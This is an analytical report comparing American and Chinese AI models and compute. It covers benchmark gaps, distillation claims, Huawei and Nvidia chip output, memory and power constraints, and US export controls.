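Broad evaluations consistently put the best American model ahead of the best Chinese one, but one published estimate puts the gap at 2.7% and another at nine months. Estimates differ mostly because some analysts compare scores, while others count the months a Chinese developer needed to match an American model's score. The choice of tests also matters, because Chinese models do better on well-known public tests than on tests their developers have never seen.

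### What a gap of 2.7% means

The smallest estimate of the gap comes from Stanford HAI, which used scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

That percentage has no useful meaning. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. By the standard chess formula, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

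chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is its lead in points. A lead of 39 points gives 55.6%, so voters would choose the American model about five times in nine. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, they would still choose it five times in nine, but the gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

Five votes in nine is a small advantage, so Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed" is fair as a description of which answers people like. But Arena's voters ask whatever they want, and when both models answer an ordinary question well, votes divide about equally, even if only one model could finish a long programming job. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their scores by adapting their models to Arena.

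The same chapter claims that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025. Its figures for February 2025 offer little support for this, since they put DeepSeek's R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

### Scores that combine many tests

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. That 18-point gap looks much worse for China than earlier gaps. In April, the best Chinese open-weight models were six points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's new Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task.

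Some of the change since July reflects real progress by American companies. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world that month to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index more than once between July and November, and Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the new ones, such as a test of how often a model makes up facts. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 after a change in September, although the older and weaker GPT-5.5 had scored 60 in April.

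Testers have good reason to change tests once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, because weaker models can then catch up on those tests while the leaders improve at things they don't measure. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each.

The scores also depend on how much computation a model may use on each answer. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest setting and ties with its American rivals at 62 one setting lower. That difference accounts for three points of the 18-point gap, but it doesn't fully explain why EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi only 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index in early December.

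### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI measures the gap in months, which is easier to interpret than a gap in points. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and counts the time since the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

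The lag between Chinese and American models grows every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI later gave it 151.6 on a scale where GPT-5 has 150. The best American score had passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day it came out, and more than six months behind by the end of May.

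Other analysts have made similar estimates in different ways:

- **Open and closed models.** Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.
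- **Days to reach an earlier score.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had set earlier, using another index from Artificial Analysis.
- **Length of tasks.** Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data from the research group METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.
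- **Government tests.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) works for a government that wants America to lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

| Estimate | Models compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
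| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |

Comparing open with closed models is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

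The estimated gap depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open-weight model must actually score higher. Raschka's figure may also be low because it counts only how long a follower took to reach an earlier score. That count stops when the follower's model comes out, while Epoch AI's daily average also includes the wait for the follower's next model.

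### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Most of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's results, it was level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI found almost no gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on familiar kinds of problems. V4 Pro scored 97% against 100% on one mathematics competition, and 90% against 96% on a well-known set of science questions. The gap was much wider on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, where V4 Pro scored 44% against 78%, and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, where it scored 46% against 79%.

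CAISI combines its tests by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It calculates the chance of success with the same formula as Arena, but with d as the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Arena voters preferred the best American model only 56% of the time. Both results can be right, because the gap can look tiny in a vote on everyday answers and large on difficult tasks.

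DeepSeek acknowledges in its own paper that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek's published scores suggest a smaller gap.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models from many developers four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably work harder at raising their scores on public tests. Private tests are better evidence of how a model will handle new work, so the practical gap is probably nearer the upper end of the published range.

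Kimi K3's results varied widely depending on who chose the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, across 35 benchmarks Moonshot published in July, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. These counts give narrow wins the same weight as large losses. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on a popular programming benchmark but tenth on one built around practical office and agent work.

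A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested only hacking skills and found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models:

- In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
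- Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can get from them. The testers also call their findings preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill comes from a single benchmark.

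Even a wide gap in hacking scores may amount to only a few months. In an earlier analysis, the British testers put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's results fit that pattern. An Epoch AI report cited by Tom's Hardware put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in capabilities. Gaps of that length are compatible with Kimi K3's low scores if American models have been improving at hacking very fast. For someone defending a power grid, the difference in what the models can do matters more than the number of months.

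### The DeepSeek R1 episode

The belief that China has almost caught up dates largely from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had announced the first such model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT as the most popular in Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 20% within days, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Major American technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value because investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

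DeepSeek found a simple way to train reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program scores each one by fixed rules, such as whether the final result is correct, then makes the better answers more likely. DeepSeek didn't need human-written worked examples or a second model to judge the answers.

R1 did bring China unusually close, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap at about that time. But the gap soon widened again. OpenAI released its next major reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch AI's index until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly did so nine months later, in late January 2026.

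The episode shows that a good team can quickly reproduce a new method once another company has proved that it works. Keeping up was harder, probably because reasoning training needed little compute at first and American companies then used far more. OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased the share of their compute that they use for the later stages of training, which fits that explanation. Qian thinks many people in Washington are still reacting to the shock of R1, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models trailing American ones.

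### How much distillation explains

American officials instead say that Chinese models stay close because of improper distillation. In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up its accusations and suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Neither the accusations nor the denials establish how many months it takes off the Chinese lag.

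The Institute for Progress expected America's 16-fold advantage in compute to give its models a 13-month lead over Chinese ones. It observed a lead of 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation. By its figures, each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months to the expected lead, so a 6.5-month lead corresponds to a fourfold advantage. Chinese companies therefore perform as if they had four times as much compute as they do.

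This method wrongly attributes to distillation everything the compute ratio leaves unexplained. Chinese companies also keep up by reading American papers, buying training materials later at lower prices, and designing models that need less computation. Any error in the two starting figures also affects the result. If the real compute ratio were eight, perhaps because the count misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the expected lead would be just under ten months. With CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, that would leave less than two months to explain. With the original ratio and Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap, about ten months would remain unexplained. The figure of 6.5 months is therefore a rough estimate of the combined effect of everything that helps Chinese companies keep up, including distillation.

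The test results offer some indirect evidence of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A distilled model should do best on the kinds of questions the stronger model answers freely, and worse on those the stronger model's developer blocks. Kimi K3 came close to the American models in general but was far behind in hacking, where American companies restrict their models' answers. The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. But a model would show much the same pattern if its developer had trained it heavily on problems resembling public benchmarks, or had put little work into hacking.

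R1 is evidence against distillation as the main explanation. DeepSeek's chatbot was the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning. OpenAI had not shown users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied it step by step from what users could see.

Better evidence of how much distillation helps Chinese models may come soon. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble as a result. If distillation has kept Chinese models several months closer to American ones, the gap should widen over the next year. But Chinese companies lost access to many rented chips at about the same time, which will make it hard to separate the two causes.

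### Models that companies hold back

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Leading American companies don't always release their best models, for safety or business reasons, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. In April, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a significant advance on earlier models.

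Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to hold models back, since they win users mainly by releasing them. The closed Chinese models that outsiders can test are no stronger than the open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index in April, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6. So the gap between the models American and Chinese developers can use internally is probably larger than the public gap, though outsiders can't say by how much.

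A hospital choosing a model cares about the ones it can buy, but a government worried about cyberattacks, or about AI speeding up AI research, has more reason to care about models that companies have not released.

### Forecasts

Few people have made precise forecasts about which country will have the best model. Justin Lin made one of the clearest, estimating a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company will have it within three to five years.

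In *Prediction*, Dborin looked at how long open-weight models had taken to catch up with closed ones and predicted that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

Mozilla's figures suggest a similar crossover. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. But the data end on 1 September, before most of this autumn's American releases, and a small error in either rate would change the date substantially.

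Other observers expect the gap to widen. Tom's Hardware projects that it could reach nine months, based on Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months plus the possible effects of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. A gap of about that size is quite possible, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may already be growing because American companies use AI to build their next models.

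Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as permanently catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It makes no forecast about countries, but its description fits the record since 2023 better than a steadily widening or narrowing gap does. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within a few months of the frontier, most notably with R1 and Kimi K3, and American companies have then pulled further ahead. A Chinese company could take the lead only if it found an important method first or if American companies slowed down.

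## How many AI chips each country has and can make

Nobody knows exactly how much more compute the United States has than China, and published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%. They differ mainly because some analysts count chips by where they are, others by who owns them or who uses them.

### Location, ownership and use

Epoch AI's figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China show where the chips delivered since 2022 ended up, based on customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* instead assigns chips to companies, mostly using what Nvidia and other sellers disclose about their customers, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. Some people still quote an older estimate from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large AI systems.

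| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs data | Location of chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Chips owned by each country's companies, without smuggled ones | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Location of large AI systems in early 2025 | 75% | 15% |

The 71% in the table is the share that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned at the end of 2025.

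Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, while Chinese import records seem to include some of them. Five per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide is about 860,000. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9% of the world total. The closeness to 10% may be partly luck, since the smuggling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

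Companies often use chips that they don't own or that are located in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Chinese developers also rent chips, many of them in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026, chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies and a third of their compute in clusters large enough to train frontier models. The rented chips in those clusters amounted to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

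Estimates of China's total compute, including rented chips, have risen quickly. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, gave nearly the same number, though ChinaTalk considered that result accurate only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, and ChinaTalk's November figures imply about six million. The institute expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips, but it made that forecast before Washington restricted overseas rentals.

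Several widely quoted figures don't measure AI compute. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and wants to sell to China, said on a podcast that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk replied in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that such a count includes the chips in washing machines and car engines. China's industry ministry also publishes a figure for national computing power, which is more than 6,000 times what the Top500 list of supercomputers shows for the country, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). But the two figures aren't comparable, and the Top500 ranks machines by a test of scientific calculation.

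### What Huawei and Nvidia make in a year

Huawei supplies about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, so its output is a fair guide to what China can make for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
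| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and each is 6.6 times as powerful, so its total output of computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei trails more because its chips are weaker than because it makes fewer of them. These figures put Huawei's output just under McGuire's estimate of 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks the share could be 6% at most.

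Comparing only these two companies understates the national gap. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. If Huawei's 80% share is right, China's other chipmakers add only about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

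H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, but some work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads at 4 terabytes a second, half the speed of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI guesses that the Huawei chip costs about $20,000, half the B300's price, so the two may offer similar memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably still gives its chip the advantage in practice.

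### Why China cannot yet make enough

An AI chip has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Chipmakers produce dies by lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones and builds up each fine pattern in several exposures. Each extra exposure adds time, expense and a chance of error.

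SMIC's best mass-production process is 7-nanometre, a label that now refers to a generation of technology rather than a measurement. It fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. China has struggled even with simpler equipment. The market commentator Shayne Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that a 28-nanometre machine a Shanghai company announced in 2023 has not gone into use.

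Huawei could partly make up for low density with bigger dies, but then fewer of them would work. One defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²).

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137 mm² phone-chip dies work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies would at the same defect rate. Huawei seems to have responded by making its dies smaller. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm², and the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the example's defect rate, this would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. But smaller dies provide less computing power. The 950 has about half as much as an H100, while the 910C has about 76% as much.

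Analysts estimate that SMIC's actual yield is low. Heffernan reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 26% in September 2026, compared with 90% at TSMC. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that in 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated a yield of 30% for an earlier Huawei chip and expected 70% by 2027. The estimates may cover different chips, but they show no sign of the improvement the bank expected.

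Even so, SMIC can probably make more logic dies than Huawei has memory for. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to get around. To write each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A chip holding 100 gigabytes of parameters could read them 80 times a second at the B300's speed, but only 16 times at the speed of Huawei's 950PR, which uses a more ordinary type of memory. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR mainly for processing users' questions, when the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. It reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

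CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing very little HBM at the start of 2026. Until now Huawei has relied on foreign memory. Before American controls took effect, it stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, half will use a more ordinary kind of memory, about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 will use HBM made in China.

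Developers get less out of Huawei's chips because CANN, its software for running AI on them, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, which programmers have spent years improving. Software can matter as much as hardware. In one test on identical Nvidia machines, one program for running models produced nearly five times as many tokens a second as another. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after engineers sent by Huawei could not complete a training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

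### The outlook to 2030

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to approach the computing power of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. On paper, Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the computing power of an Ascend 950, and its Rubin chip has 17.5 times. ServerNews reports that Huawei has moved its next training chip, the 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027. Huawei plans to double its chips' computing power with that generation, which would cut Rubin's advantage to about ninefold if the company can deliver the chip in quantity.

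Chinese factories are rapidly expanding production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. McGuire also expects Huawei to fall further behind, to 2% of Nvidia's output in 2027.

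Extra memory would do little to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's figures, because Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China's factories can supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together give it an advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 its lead in memory should shrink to 11 times but its lead in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Even smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic supply of HBM, an implausible amount, would raise Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

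In a very optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would still be less than what Nvidia makes in 2026. It would have roughly doubled every year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another and joins them with dense copper connections. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei reports that LogicFolding raised transistor density by 54% in a phone chip this year, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

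AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A stack works only if both dies work, so the 70% yield in Epoch AI's phone example falls to about 50% for a pair, and the 12% yield for large dies falls to between 1% and 2%. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. Huawei doesn't plan to stack its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia expects to do so in 2028 with much denser dies.

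Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine, and it has nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's competing 72-chip system. A newer design links 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data may queue in transit. Such a cluster suits mixture-of-experts models because programmers can spread the models' many parts across the chips. Larger clusters make better use of Huawei's chips but don't increase the number it has.

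There is a reasonable case for expecting faster progress from China. SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers should reach 80,000 a month in 2027, and Huawei is building its own factories. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's current chips. China has decades of experience in packaging, which joins dies and memory into a finished chip, and American export controls don't cover most die-stacking machines. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help Huawei fix its software, as American developers have long done for Nvidia. Analysts quoted in Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* think Huawei systems may replace part of the lost overseas compute by 2027.

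Those gains would have to happen at the same time to make much difference, because more memory helps weak chips only a little, and stronger chips need more memory and better yields. The case is more convincing for the 2030s. In the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one forecaster thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because China may have extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines by then and the United States may be short of electricity.

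### What electricity can and cannot do

China is adding power plants much faster than the United States. According to figures Heffernan collected, China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity and 119 of wind in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts from large plants of all kinds. China added another 253 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, while the United States plans to add 86 in the whole year. These figures overstate the difference in usable power, since solar panels produce nothing at night. Qian also points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. But China clearly has more spare power for new data centres. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028.

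Cheap electricity makes up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, at least for now. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, and Nvidia's competing system does 2.3 times as much computing per kilowatt. Nvidia machines with the same computing power would draw about 243 kilowatts. At an illustrative price of six cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs Huawei's customer about $170,000 a year. By comparison, the system's 384 chips cost about $6 million at Morgan Stanley's 2025 price estimate. Some Chinese local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres. The efficiency gap is larger with Nvidia's newest machines, which do four to five times as much computing per kilowatt as Huawei's.

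But electricity cannot replace missing chips. Huang asked on the same podcast why China couldn't use four or ten times as many chips, given its cheap energy. To match Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would have to make about 39 million of its weaker chips, 26 times as many as it does.

Huawei has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has 170 megawatts for its computers and as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips, and it cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the chips could use. It checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips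 and 8,000 older ones. Together, these equal about a seventh of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025.

Horinger has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most of the gap is due to Horinger's smaller scale, and a small part is due to its less efficient chips. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so using them with the same electrical power would bring Horinger to about 18% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have about twice its current electrical power and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

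A larger data centre than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). DeepSeek plans to build a data centre of about one gigawatt nearby, nearly six times Horinger's present power, and fill it mostly with Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028 if Huawei can supply the chips.

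Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest and that China has spare power but lacks the chips to use it. Some data centres in western China run at only 20–30% of capacity, partly because they lack advanced chips and partly because they are far from customers and demand is weak. This supports the claim about spare power but not the claim that energy will decide the contest, because the power gives China no advantage until it has the chips. Electricity shortages in the United States could still narrow the gap if American companies had chips they could not power.

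### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of the American lead in chips depends on factories in Taiwan. The United States imported more than $450 billion of computer hardware and semiconductors in 2025, and its trade deficit with Taiwan almost doubled, according to *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* (Tom's Hardware). TSMC is investing heavily in American factories, but they will take years to replace much of what Taiwan makes. American chipmakers also depend on China. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy originates there, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths they need.

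China's economy would still suffer more than the United States' from a break in chip supplies. Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed, by tracing chips through tables of what each industry buys from others. A likely reason is that Chinese factories build many phones, computers and other goods around imported chips.

That estimate covers whole economies, and the effect on frontier AI could be very different. If Taiwan's factories stopped, Nvidia would lose nearly all its new supply, while SMIC could keep making dies for Huawei as long as it could maintain its foreign machines. China's share of new AI chips would then rise sharply, even as its economy suffered more. The United States would still have most of the chips already in use, which would protect its lead for a time.

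## What export controls have and have not stopped

American export controls have left Chinese companies with far fewer chips than they want, but those companies still use American chips on a large scale. They have bought some legally, smuggled others and rented many more in foreign data centres. Chinese chip designers have also had chips made in foreign factories. The US government has changed its rules several times, sometimes loosening them.

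### Four years of changing rules

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls the October 2022 controls the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China |
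| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the most advanced chipmaking machines, add restrictions of their own |
| October 2023 | Washington extends the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and to Chinese companies' foreign branches |
| December 2024 | Washington adds high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine |
| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, and the Trump administration says it won't enforce it |
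| April–July 2025 | Washington halts sales of Nvidia's H20, then allows them again |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies in other countries |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 limits. The administration reversed its ban on the chip after three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Before the ban, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined arithmetic speed equalled that of only about 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. They probably accepted that price because the H20 has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

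### What American companies may sell in December 2026

Nvidia is allowed to sell only the H20 and H200 to China, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). AMD is allowed to sell the comparable MI325X. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration did not approve the request, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

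Each sale of an H200 or MI325X to China needs a licence. BIS refused these licences by default until January 2026 and now decides case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. A company may ship to China at most half the quantity it ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

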